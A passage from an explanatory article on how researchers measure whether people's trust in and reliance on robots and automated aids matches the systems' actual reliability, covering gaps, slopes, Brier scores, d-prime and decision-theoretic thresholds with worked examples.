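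Detailed written criteria can reduce disagreement. The TRI team had a second group check about 27% of their nearly 2,700 runs on physical robots, and the two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of these. But those reviewers applied the researchers' criteria, which may not be what workers care about. Suppose the picking robot gets 80 of 100 items into the box but crumples the packaging of eight of those 80. The researcher counts 80 successes, and a worker who has to repack crumpled items counts 72. If the worker then estimates 72%, the eight-point gap comes from a different definition of success. Researchers can detect this by asking participants to label the attempts they watch and calculating the success rate under both sets of labels.

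A plain success rate also counts every failure equally. In the battery experiment by Alhaji and colleagues, the arm's failures ranged from getting stuck to hitting a battery and causing a virtual explosion. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The first mostly failed by not grasping the bar or by dropping it. The second picked the bar up every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Someone working beside the robot would need to watch for different things with each policy.

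Some researchers give partial credit for incomplete attempts. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a statistical method for comparing policies on these graded scores. Graded scores contain information that a success rate leaves out, but they are harder to compare with trust, because a worker who expects eight successes in ten hasn't predicted how much partial credit the robot will earn.

It is simpler to count each kind of failure and ask people about each one separately. Suppose one picking robot leaves 20 of every 100 items in the tote and another crushes 20 of every 100. A worker who expects 80 successes from each is right about both success rates but may not know that the second robot crushes items. The researcher can find out by also asking how many items out of 100 each robot will damage.

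## How is a person's trust compared with the robot's reliability?

Suppose the picking robot succeeds on 80% of its picks and a worker rates their trust in it at 70 out of 100. Researchers could check the worker's calibration by subtracting one number from the other, but most use other methods. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust in automated systems, including a few robots. The most common method was to compare people's trust in more reliable and less reliable systems. Some researchers correlated trust with reliability. In 18 papers, researchers measured how far people's behaviour departed from the ideal, which scores reliance rather than trust.

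Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed only papers that took account of what the system could do, so they excluded experiments that just tested whether an explanation raised trust.

### Comparing more and less reliable systems

In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, Li (2025) had people share the driving with an automated system in a simulator. The system was 100%, 75% or 50% reliable, and people trusted it more when it was more reliable. Researchers often treat a result like this as evidence of calibration.

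Wischnewski and colleagues object that the comparison is only relative. Suppose workers' trust ratings average 80 for a robot that succeeds 60% of the time and 95 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The workers rank the robots correctly but overtrust both. Average ratings of 30 and 50 would also rank the robots correctly, but the workers would then undertrust both. The test can't detect either error because it compares the ratings only with each other, not with the success rates.

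A statistically significant difference in trust between two robots doesn't show that trust matches their reliability, since a large enough sample can make even a difference between trust scores of 80 and 81 significant. Finding no significant difference can be more informative, because if people really trust two robots of different reliability equally, their trust must be wrong for at least one of them.

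In 49 of the 96 papers, people were split into groups, and each person experienced only one version of the system. Such an experiment can show that average trust differs between groups, but not how much any one person's trust would change if the robot got worse.

### Gaps and slopes

Researchers can compare trust with reliability more directly using three simple quantities:

- signed gap = trust − reliability
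- absolute gap = the size of the signed gap, ignoring whether it is positive or negative
- slope = change in trust / change in reliability

A positive signed gap means overtrust and a negative one means undertrust. The slope measures trust sensitivity and equals 1 when trust rises by one point for every percentage point of reliability.

Suppose three people each work with two robots, one 60% reliable and the other 90% reliable, and rate their trust in each from 0 to 100. Assume for now that points on the scale correspond to percentages of successful picks.

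| Person | Trust at 60% | Trust at 90% | Slope | Signed gaps | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 75 | 0.17 | +10, −15 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 1 | −30, −30 | −30 | 30 |

All three trust the better robot more and so pass the ordering test, but only B is calibrated. A hardly distinguishes between the robots, overtrusting the worse one and undertrusting the better one. C's trust differs between the robots by the right amount but is 30 points too low for both.

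The slope reveals A's problem but not C's. The mean signed gap reveals C's problem but not A's, because A's two errors nearly cancel, averaging only −2.5. The mean absolute gap shows that both A and C are miscalibrated but not in which direction. A researcher therefore needs to report the signed gap at each level of reliability as well as any average.

Errors can also cancel between people. If half of a group overtrusts a robot by 20 points and the other half undertrusts it by 20, the group's mean signed gap is zero even though nobody is calibrated.

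Correlating trust with reliability, the second most direct method in the survey, would not distinguish A, B and C. With only two robots, anyone who trusts the more reliable robot more has a correlation of 1, whether the difference in trust is five points or 50. With more robots, the correlation measures how closely the ratings follow a straight line, but not whether that line is too flat, too steep or too low.

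Trust that changes too much is also miscalibrated. Someone who rates the two robots at 50 and 100 has a slope of 1.67, undertrusting the worse robot by ten points and overtrusting the better one by ten. When Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) proposed trust sensitivity as a measure in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, they cautioned that very sensitive people may be overreacting to changes in reliability (quoted by Wischnewski and colleagues).

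An average slope can hide differences between people. If half of a group has a slope of 0 and the other half has a slope of 2, the average is 1, the ideal slope. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), a study of 225 people who searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons, starts from the observation that the same change in an automated system can alter some people's trust a lot and other people's very little.

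### The calibration curve

A calibration curve shows the gaps and the slope together. To draw one, the researcher plots a person's trust at each level of reliability on Lee and See's diagram. B's line lies on the diagonal, where trust equals reliability. C's line runs parallel to it, 30 points below.

A's line is nearly flat and crosses the diagonal. If the line is straight between the two points, it crosses at 72% reliability, where A would look perfectly calibrated by coincidence. A researcher who tests more than two levels of reliability can also see whether trust changes evenly or drops suddenly below some level.

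### Which kind of calibration predicts performance?

Merritt and colleagues asked whether well-calibrated people actually do better at a task. People screened X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid, without a robot, while the aid's reliability changed. The researchers distinguished three kinds of calibration:

- perceptual accuracy, or how close a person's estimate of the aid's reliability is to the truth at one point in time
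- perceptual sensitivity, or how much that estimate changes when the aid's reliability changes
- trust sensitivity, or how much the person's trust changes when the aid's reliability changes

Only perceptual accuracy was significantly associated with performing the task well and noticing the aid's failures. Even together, the three measures explained little of the difference between people.

This is some evidence for asking people to estimate reliability and calculating the gap, rather than only checking whether their trust moves in the right direction. But the association may not mean that accurate estimates improved performance. People who are good at finding weapons in X-ray images can also see more easily when the aid is wrong, which would help them estimate its reliability.

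Researchers still distinguish the sensitivity of people's reliability estimates from their calibration. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates both as people gain experience with an automated decision aid and as the aid's errors become easier or harder to notice.

### Ratios

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring calibration as a ratio instead of a gap. They want to compare trust with capability, reliance with capability, and trust with reliance, all on scales with a true zero. They describe a planned experiment with about 100 people but report no results.

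In one design, people play an online game in which they sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand over any share of the work to an automated agent called Otto. Otto always sorts correctly but is only fast enough to handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces, depending on the round. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and people rate their trust in Otto and in themselves. The game first adjusts the belt's speed so that each person can sort about 80% of the pieces alone. This prevents differences in skill from determining how much help people need.

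The simplest such ratio would be trust divided by capability, with 1 as a perfect match. It exaggerates errors when capability is low. If someone's trust is ten points too high, the ratio is 1.5 (30/20) when Otto can handle 20% of the pieces, but 1.13 (90/80) when Otto can handle 80%.

Ratios above and below 1 can also cancel out when averaged. Person A's ratios in the earlier example are 70/60 = 1.17 and 75/90 = 0.83, which average exactly 1. Ratios are meaningful only if the trust scale has a zero that means no trust at all, and a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't.

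### Thresholds

No one's trust will match a robot's reliability exactly, so a researcher may want to ignore small gaps. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed that allows for such gaps when measuring trust while people use a chatbot. It subtracts an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It labels the person "well-calibrated" if the gap is within a threshold, and otherwise as showing over-trust or under-trust. Fifteen people used the testbed for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 recorded steps.

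All 15 sessions began in under-trust, before anyone had talked to the chatbot. The researchers set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They calculated people's initial trust from a questionnaire, on which people reported fairly high trust, averaging 5.0 out of 7. The calculated values ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, with an average of 0.66. If the researchers had started the chatbot's score at 0.66, the average participant would have counted as well calibrated with the same attitude.

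Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that the two scales are comparable, and that a general benchmark is a poor substitute for evidence about the specific task. For the next version, they recommend using task-specific evidence or leaving the person's calibration undefined until there is enough of it.

The timing of the two estimates also made participants appear to overtrust the chatbot before they had seen its flawed answers. An observer lowered the chatbot's score before a flawed answer reached the participant, but the participant's score could change only after they read and rated the answer. In one legal session, the gap rose to +0.38 when the observer recorded a flaw, then fell to +0.16 at the next step, once the participant had responded.

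The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. The researchers considered legal tasks the riskiest, so they gave them the strictest threshold and expected the system to intervene most readily there. But legal tasks had the smallest share of steps outside the threshold, at 64%, because the gaps were smaller. Across all tasks, the median absolute gap was 0.15, about twice the thresholds, and the system found miscalibration on 72% of steps.

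A threshold for classifying people's trust also has to allow for uncertainty about the robot's reliability. If a researcher has tested the picking robot on only 20 items, a seven-point threshold would often classify people based on chance variation in the test results.

### Does a trust rating of 70 mean 70%?

Gaps, ratios and thresholds assume that trust and reliability are in the same units. On a slider from 0 to 100, someone who chooses 70 may mean that they expect 70% of picks to succeed, or only that they trust the robot quite a lot.

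In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, which did not involve a robot, 418 people judged an AI system that detects skin cancer. For each of 15 images, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the system's prediction, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The averages were 70, 70 and 72, and the correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so people seem to have treated the questions as nearly the same.

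This partly supports reading a trust slider as an estimate of success, at least when people answer both questions together. But seeing the sliders together may have encouraged people to set them alike. A high correlation doesn't show that the units match, because someone who always rates their trust 20 points below their estimate of accuracy has a correlation of 1. The close averages are better evidence, though differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

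The study then compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance, including accuracy, precision (the share of its melanoma verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of real melanomas that it found). Average trust during the task was close to the accuracy people had experienced, while scores on a separate trust questionnaire were mostly closest to recall. According to the paper, these matches could be due to chance. With six measures to compare against, an average rating around 70 is quite likely to be near one of them, so researchers should choose the measure before looking at the ratings.

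The same study shows how the gap between trust and performance can be misread even when its units are right. Each person saw one of five sets of images, and the system's performance differed between sets. The set explained about 6% of the variation in people's trust during the task, but on average 31% of the variation in the distance between their trust and the system's performance. The paper suggests that people were picking up on differences in the quality of the predictions.

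However, much of that increase would occur even if nobody had noticed the differences in accuracy. If everyone had answered 70 for every set, the gap between their ratings and the system's actual accuracy would still have differed between sets, because the accuracy differed. Researchers can check whether people noticed by looking at the ratings themselves, which varied much less than the gap did.

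Some researchers rescale trust ratings in a way that removes information needed to measure calibration. In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) converted each person's ratings so that their lowest became 0 and their highest became 1. This makes it easier to compare people who use the scale differently, but it erases their overall level of trust. Someone who only gave ratings from 5 to 7 ends up with the same range as someone who used the whole scale from 1 to 7. A person whose trust perfectly matched the accuracy of seven systems, ranging from 30% to 90%, would get scores from 0 to 1, and so would seem to undertrust the worst system by 30 points and overtrust the best by 10.

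Another approach is to ask people whether they think their trust is appropriate. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The study had no such evidence, so it used people's judgments of whether their trust matched the system's performance. These judgments can't reveal most overtrust, because a worker who knew they were overestimating the robot would presumably lower their estimate.

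### Asking for success estimates

Researchers can put trust and reliability in the same units by asking people to estimate the robot's reliability, with a question such as "How many of the next 100 picks will succeed?" The question should specify what counts as success and what mix of items the robot will handle.

Yu and colleagues asked for such estimates as well as trust ratings. Thirty people acted as quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. They couldn't see the glasses and had only a warning light to tell them which ones might be faulty. They checked 30 glasses with each of seven versions of the warning system, which ranged in accuracy from 30% to 90%. After each glass, they learned whether it was faulty and estimated how accurate the system had been so far.

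After five glasses, people's average estimates already differed significantly between the systems. By the end, they had ranked all seven correctly, and their estimates for the three most accurate systems were close to the truth. However, their average estimates for the 50%, 40% and 30% accurate systems were still off by more than ten percentage points, which the ordering test would not have detected.

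These people had seen every outcome and were estimating a system's past accuracy, so their answers partly measured their memory. A question about the next 100 picks measures what people expect, which can reasonably differ from what they remember. For example, a worker may correctly remember a success rate of 60% but expect 80% from now on because they know an engineer has just replaced the robot's suction cup.

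A worker may estimate a robot's reliability perfectly and still not trust it near their hands, so the estimate measures only part of trust. People also usually lose nothing by estimating carelessly, which is one reason to have them bet instead.

### Betting on the robot

Violette and colleagues measured perceived reliability with real-money bets. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in a bin. Each person started with $10. Before each of three videos, they bet $2 on either the robot or a fair coin toss, and lost the $2 if the bet failed. They also rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5.

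The first video differed between 11 groups of about 30 people. In one group, the robot simply succeeded. Five groups saw one of these failures:

- a slip, in which the robot didn't open its gripper and pushed the bottle instead of picking it up
- a lapse, in which it reached for the bottle, froze for 15 seconds and withdrew
- three kinds of mistake, in which it put a reusable thermos in the bin, put a stapler in the bin, or put a marker pen in a mug

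The other five groups saw the same failures, but each was followed by a success in the same video. Everyone then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded.

The researchers scored each answer by the person's confidence, making it positive if they bet on the robot and negative if they chose the coin. This "signed confidence" runs from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how much the average changed from the bets before the first video to the bets after it. The standard errors are between about 0.7 and 0.9.

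| First video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Marker in mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Stapler in bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Thermos in bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | | +1.31 |

The slip and the lapse seem to have reduced trust the most. One explanation Violette and colleagues offer for the differences between the mistakes is that people gave the robot partial credit for putting the thermos or the stapler in the bin, where the bottle should have gone. The robot would get no such credit for putting the marker in a mug. Many viewers also thought the thermos video showed a success.

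The ranking of failures is tentative. Before the study, the researchers planned to correct for multiple tests and to treat only p-values below 0.05 as strong evidence. The difference between the five failures had a corrected p-value of 0.068, so they describe the evidence as weak. The evidence that success matters is much stronger. The average fell by 1.64 among people who saw only a failure and rose by 1.12 among people whose first video included a success.

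After the last two videos, 95% of people chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Unlike the earlier three choices, this one involved no money. The people who had first seen only a failure still had a lower average score than the others (3.88 against 4.58).

A lower score makes sense after a failure. People who begin by treating every success rate as equally likely should expect success 60% of the time after one failure and two successes, and 80% of the time after three successes. But a researcher can't tell whether 3.88 is too high for someone who should expect 60%, because signed confidence is not a probability.

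The choice of bet shows only whether a person thinks the robot's chance of success is above or below 50%. Both bets have the same stakes, so people who agree about the robot should choose the same way, regardless of their appetite for risk. The confidence rating is supposed to show how far the person's belief is from 50%, but it has no fixed units, and a person can be confident in a bet without believing that the odds are extreme. Someone who is certain that the robot succeeds 40% of the time should be very confident in choosing the coin, and would score −5. Someone who vaguely suspects that the robot almost always fails might score only −2, although their estimate of its reliability is lower.

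A researcher could estimate the worker's subjective probability more closely by replacing the coin with a series of lotteries with different chances of winning. If a worker prefers betting on the picking robot to a lottery with a 70% chance, but prefers a lottery with an 80% chance to the robot, they probably believe that the robot's success rate is between 70% and 80%. The researcher could then compare this range with the robot's record. To encourage honest answers, the researcher can pick one of the worker's choices at random at the end and pay them according to its outcome.

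### The Brier score

If a worker estimates the chance of success before every pick, a researcher can score all the estimates with the Brier score, a method that Brier introduced in 1950:

Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

The estimate is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better. If the worker says 80% and the pick succeeds, the penalty is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If the pick fails, the penalty is (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64.

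Under this score, workers get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. For example, a worker who believes a pick has an 80% chance of success can expect an average penalty of 0.16 for saying 80%, but 0.20 for saying 60% or 100%.

Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, explain how to divide the Brier score into parts. Their experiments tested people's confidence in their own visual judgments and involved no robot, but the arithmetic is the same. The researcher groups together all the occasions on which a person gave the same estimate and finds the actual success rate in each group. Then:

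Brier score = overall rate × (1 − overall rate) + calibration − resolution

- calibration = average of (estimate − success rate in its group)²
- resolution = average of (success rate in the group − overall rate)²

Both averages weight each group by its share of the estimates. A lower calibration value is better, and 0 means that the estimates match the success rates perfectly. Resolution, sometimes called discrimination, measures how well the estimates separate likely successes from likely failures, and a higher value is better.

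Suppose the picking robot handles 50 boxes, with 48 successes, and 50 bags, with 32 successes. Its overall rate is 80%, so the first term is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Four workers might make these estimates:

| Estimates | Mean signed gap | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 96% for boxes, 64% for bags | 0 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.134 |
| 100% for boxes, 90% for bags | +15 points | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.169 |
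| 70% for boxes, 90% for bags | 0 | 0.068 | 0.026 | 0.202 |

The worker who says 80% every time and the worker who says 96% and 64% are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell which picks are risky, so the second has a better Brier score. The worker who says 70% and 90% gives the higher estimate to the items the robot picks less reliably. Their mean signed gap is still zero, but their calibration value shows the error. Their resolution is as good as that of the two workers who ranked the items correctly, because resolution depends only on whether the groups have different success rates, not on which group received the higher estimate.

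Baranski and Petrusic also plot calibration curves from such groups, but their axes are the reverse of Lee and See's, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the actual success rate on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal therefore represent underconfidence, whereas on Lee and See's diagram they represent overtrust.

In one set of experiments, people were overconfident about difficult judgments and underconfident about easy ones. Telling them after each difficult judgment whether they had been right improved their resolution but not their calibration. If the same is true of judgments about robots, workers who watch the results of many picks may learn which items are risky but still expect too many successes overall.

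The total Brier score is unsuitable for comparing people who worked with different robots. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time, a worker who always says 80% undertrusts it by 19 points but gets a Brier score of 0.046. The perfectly calibrated worker in the example, who said 80% for every item, gets a much worse score of 0.16 because that worker's robot is harder to predict. The calibration values, 0.036 and 0, correctly show that the second worker is better calibrated.

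The calibration value also needs many picks in each group. If a worker says 80% just twice, the success rate in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the worker will seem miscalibrated however good their judgment is. Combining estimates between 70% and 89% would make the group larger but hide the difference between a worker who said 70% and one who said 89%.

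## How is reliance scored against what the robot gets right and wrong?

A worker can accurately estimate a picking robot's chances of success and still stop the wrong picks. To score the worker's decisions, a researcher has to compare each one with what the robot would have done if left alone.

### Two workers with the same reliance rate

Suppose the robot would succeed on 80 of 100 picks. Two workers, Dana and Eli, each let 80 picks run and stop 20, so their reliance rates both equal the robot's reliability. A two-by-two table for each worker shows which picks they stopped:

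| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dana stops | 4 | 16 |
| Dana lets run | 16 | 64 |

| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Eli stops | 18 | 2 |
| Eli lets run | 2 | 78 |

Researchers can calculate two error rates from such a table:

- over-reliance rate = failures let run / all failures
- under-reliance rate = good picks stopped / all good picks

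Dana's over-reliance rate is 16/20, or 80%, and Eli's is 2/20, or 10%. Their under-reliance rates are 16/80, or 20%, and 2/80, or 2.5%. Dana made the right decision on 68 picks and Eli on 96. Dana would have been right on 80 by never stepping in, and someone who stepped in on 20 picks at random would, on average, do as well as Dana.

According to Benk and Sokol, researchers typically test whether trust in an AI tool is appropriate by changing how trustworthy the tool is and measuring how much people rely on it. Dana could pass such a test without knowing which picks were about to fail. If Dana randomly stopped 40 of every 100 picks by a robot with 60% reliability and 10 of every 100 by a robot with 90%, the reliance rate would match reliability perfectly.

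Researchers need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a worker who stops every pick has an over-reliance rate of zero. They also need to know how the stopped picks would have ended, which they can ensure by scripting the robot or planning its movements in advance.

### Discrimination and readiness to intervene

The error rates mix together how well a worker can tell failing picks from good ones and how readily the worker steps in. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Here the signal is a coming failure. Each pick looks risky to some degree, perhaps because of a floppy bag or a badly placed suction cup. Failing picks tend to look riskier than good ones, but the two groups overlap, so the theory represents them as overlapping bell curves. The worker steps in when the apparent risk passes a certain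 level.

D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, or how well the worker tells bad picks from good ones:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of failures the worker stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of good picks they stop. As before, z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve. Dana's rates are both 20%, so d-prime is 0. Eli's are 90% and 2.5%, so d-prime is 1.28 + 1.96, or about 3.2.

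The criterion is the level at which the worker steps in, so it measures general readiness to intervene. It equals minus half the sum of the two z values, the same formula as for the threshold c in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment with blurred images. A criterion of 0 lies midway between the two curves, and a higher one means the worker is more reluctant to step in. Dana's is 0.84 and Eli's is 0.34, although both stepped in 20 times. The intervention rate therefore doesn't measure readiness to intervene either, unless the workers discriminate equally well.

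In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) measured d-prime with a physical robot arm. Thirty-two people judged whether each of 14 planned movements would hit blocks on a table. In one condition they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was about to hit something. In the others the arm stayed still, and people saw its planned path on a monitor or through a headset that drew the path over the real arm.

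Average d-prime was 0.82 with the stop button, 0.94 with the monitor and 1.79 with the headset. With a criterion of 0, a d-prime of 0.82 means stopping about 66% of collisions and 34% of safe movements, which is a poor result for a safety button. The headset's advantage over the button may be partly due to practice, because everyone used the button first. Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of the headset and monitor, so the comparison between those two is fairer.

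D-prime becomes infinite if someone stops every failure or never stops a good pick, so researchers adjust the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials that could produce a hit, and did the same for false alarms. The same adjustment would lower Eli's d-prime from 3.24 to 3.05. It would also limit a perfect worker to 3.07 in an experiment with seven failures and seven successes, so researchers shouldn't compare high d-primes from experiments of very different lengths.

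### When relying is the better choice

Whether a worker steps in too often also depends on what each outcome costs. Let p be the chance that the robot succeeds, q the chance of success if the worker steps in, c the cost of stepping in, and L the loss from a failure. Then:

expected loss from relying = (1 − p) × L

expected loss from intervening = (1 − q) × L + c

Relying has the lower expected loss when:

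p > q − c/L

Suppose the worker succeeds with 95% of items and stepping in is a tenth as bad as a failure. The threshold is then 0.95 − 0.10, or 85%, so the worker should leave the robot alone if its chance of success on the current item is above that, and otherwise step in.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derived a rule of the same form for people who either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the problem themselves. They assumed the person is equally accurate on every problem, which may not hold in a warehouse. If a worker succeeds with only 70% of floppy bags, their threshold for bags falls to 60%, so they should leave bags to a robot that succeeds with 64% of them.

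For the examples that follow, assume that the worker succeeds with 95% of both boxes and bags. The robot succeeds with 96% of boxes and 64% of bags, and half the items are of each kind. The expected losses are:

| Policy | Loss per pick |
|---|---|
| Never step in | 0.20L |
| Let a random 80% run, like Dana | 0.19L |
| Always step in | 0.15L |
| Let boxes run, step in on bags | 0.095L |
| Decide as Eli did | 0.05L |

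A worker who can't tell one pick from another should always step in, because the robot's 80% reliability is below the threshold. Letting 80% of picks run matches that reliability but costs more than always stepping in. Over 100 picks, Dana's 16 missed failures cost 16L and her 20 interventions cost an average of 0.15L each, for a total of 19L.

A worker who can tell boxes from bags should let the robot pick all the boxes and step in on all the bags. A worker who does this relies on the robot for half the picks and stops 32 of the 80 that would have succeeded. Their under-reliance rate is 40%, twice Dana's, even though they are making the best possible use of what they can see.

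In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe Fok and Weld's distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance judges each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance judges it by whether the person or the AI was more likely to do better. The worker made 32 mistakes with the bags by the outcome-graded standard and none by the strategy-graded standard.

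Costs also determine the best criterion. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that it depends on how often the signal occurs, on d-prime, and on the ratio of the costs and benefits. With two bell curves of equal width, the formula is:

best criterion = ln[(share of good picks × cost of a needless stop) / (share of failures × saving from a needed stop)] / d-prime

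A needless stop adds 0.15L to the loss, and a needed one reduces it by 0.85L. The criterion that minimizes Eli's expected loss is therefore ln[(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.85)] / 3.24, or −0.11. Eli's actual criterion was 0.34, which is slightly too reluctant to step in. With a criterion of −0.11, Eli would stop about 24 of 100 picks instead of 20, and the total loss would fall from 5L to about 4.5L.

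### Probability matching

People sometimes behave like Dana. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of someone predicting whether a green or a blue light will come on, when green appears 70% of the time. Always predicting green is right 70% of the time, while predicting green on a random 70% of trials and blue on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Psychologists call the second strategy probability matching.

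Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied how 138 students responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The students heard and saw the alarms while busy with another task, and the experiment involved no robot. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, responding at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true, and about 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

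*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people match even when there is money at stake and no pattern they could identify or exploit. This counts against the defence that people who match may be looking for a pattern that would let them predict individual cases. Many participants rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it to them.

When a robot shows no visible warning signs, matching, or relying on the robot at a rate equal to its reliability, is never better than the best fixed policy. That policy is to always rely on the robot if its reliability is above the threshold and never rely on it if its reliability is below. A researcher who treats equal reliance and reliability rates as a sign of calibration would therefore give the best score to matching, which is a known mistake.

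Some methods aim for people to rely on a machine as often as it succeeds. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, had people either read distorted letters themselves or leave them to an AI, again without a robot. For each image, a program predicted how likely the person was to use the AI with and without seeing the AI's confidence. It compared both predictions with the AI's chance of success to decide whether to display the confidence. If the AI's chance of success is 80%, the program treats an 80% chance of reliance as perfect, although the ideal would be either 0% or 100%. The difference probably mattered little in this task, because the estimated chances of success were mostly near 0% or 100%.

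Fukuchi and Yamada scored people's decisions with an F-score. For the picking robot, this would combine the success rate among picks the worker let run with the share of good picks that the worker let run. Both are 80% for Dana, so Dana's F-score is 80% despite a d-prime of 0. A worker who never steps in scores 89%. The F-score counts needless stops and missed failures, but not the failures that the worker correctly stopped.

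### Agreement and correct decisions with a scout robot

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured how often people followed a simulated robot and how often they decided correctly. In three online missions, the robot scouted eight buildings and reported whether each was safe, and people chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took time to put on and take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

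One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes called a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Each version gave either no explanation, its confidence in the report, or a description of what its sensors had detected. The averages for the 140 people in the analysis were:

| Robot | Explanation | Agreement with robot | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
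| Always right | None | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Always right | Sensor readings | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Faulty | None | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 81.5% | 87.0% |

Agreement and correct decisions had a correlation of 0.957. This is limited evidence that the two measures are interchangeable, because 74 of the 140 people worked with the robot that was always right, and for them the measures are identical by definition. Wang and colleagues attribute the high correlation to the robot's errors being rare, at 16.7%.

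How often people agreed with the faulty robot did not differ significantly between explanation conditions, but both types of explanation significantly increased correct decisions. Someone who always followed this robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People did better than that with explanations and worse without them.

The two columns also allow a rough estimate of the over-reliance rate. Following a wrong report raises agreement but lowers correct decisions, so:

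share of decisions that followed a wrong report = (agreement + robot's error rate − correct decisions) / 2

Without explanations, people followed a wrong report in (74.2 + 16.7 − 71.9) / 2, or 9.5%, of all decisions. Dividing by the 16.7% of reports that were wrong gives an over-reliance rate of about 57%. That rate fell to about 28% when the robot gave its confidence and 34% when it described its sensor readings. Under-reliance fell from about 22% to 4% and 9%, respectively. These figures assume that every group received wrong reports at the same rate, but restarted missions could have changed that.

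Explanations therefore seem to have reduced both kinds of error. These improvements mostly cancel out in the agreement rate, because following fewer wrong reports lowers it and following more correct ones raises it.

Counting correct decisions is also an incomplete measure, because it treats needless gear and a fatal entry as equal mistakes. Mission success is more sensitive to fatal mistakes. With the faulty robot, people completed 52% of missions when it gave no explanations and 97% when it reported its confidence. Across all participants, agreement had almost no correlation with mission success (0.05).

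### Comparing the robot with the person

A researcher who can't judge individual decisions can still check whether people rely on the robot when it performs better than they do. Okamura and Yamada (2020) built a test on this idea in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*. It detects what they call over-trust when a person uses the robot although they would succeed more often themselves, and under-trust when a person does the task by hand although the robot would succeed more often. The test observes choices, so these errors are closer to over-reliance and under-reliance.

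The test needs only the person's choice and an estimate of whether the robot or the person has the higher success rate. It can't show whether the person's opinion of the robot is accurate. If the robot succeeds 85% of the time and the person would succeed 80% of the time alone, the person passes by using the robot, even if they think it succeeds 95% of the time. Someone with an accurate opinion of the robot can also fail the test by underestimating their own skill.

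In the experiment, 70 people flew a simulated drone over roads and checked 24 places for potholes. At each one, they chose between inspecting the image themselves and leaving it to the drone. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in storms. A separate group of 32 people, who inspected every image themselves, had been right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in storms.

The program showed some participants a warning when they made the wrong choice and had also done so on at least one of the previous two. The message was "This choice might not be a good idea." For groups that started in good weather, the share of inspections done by hand was:

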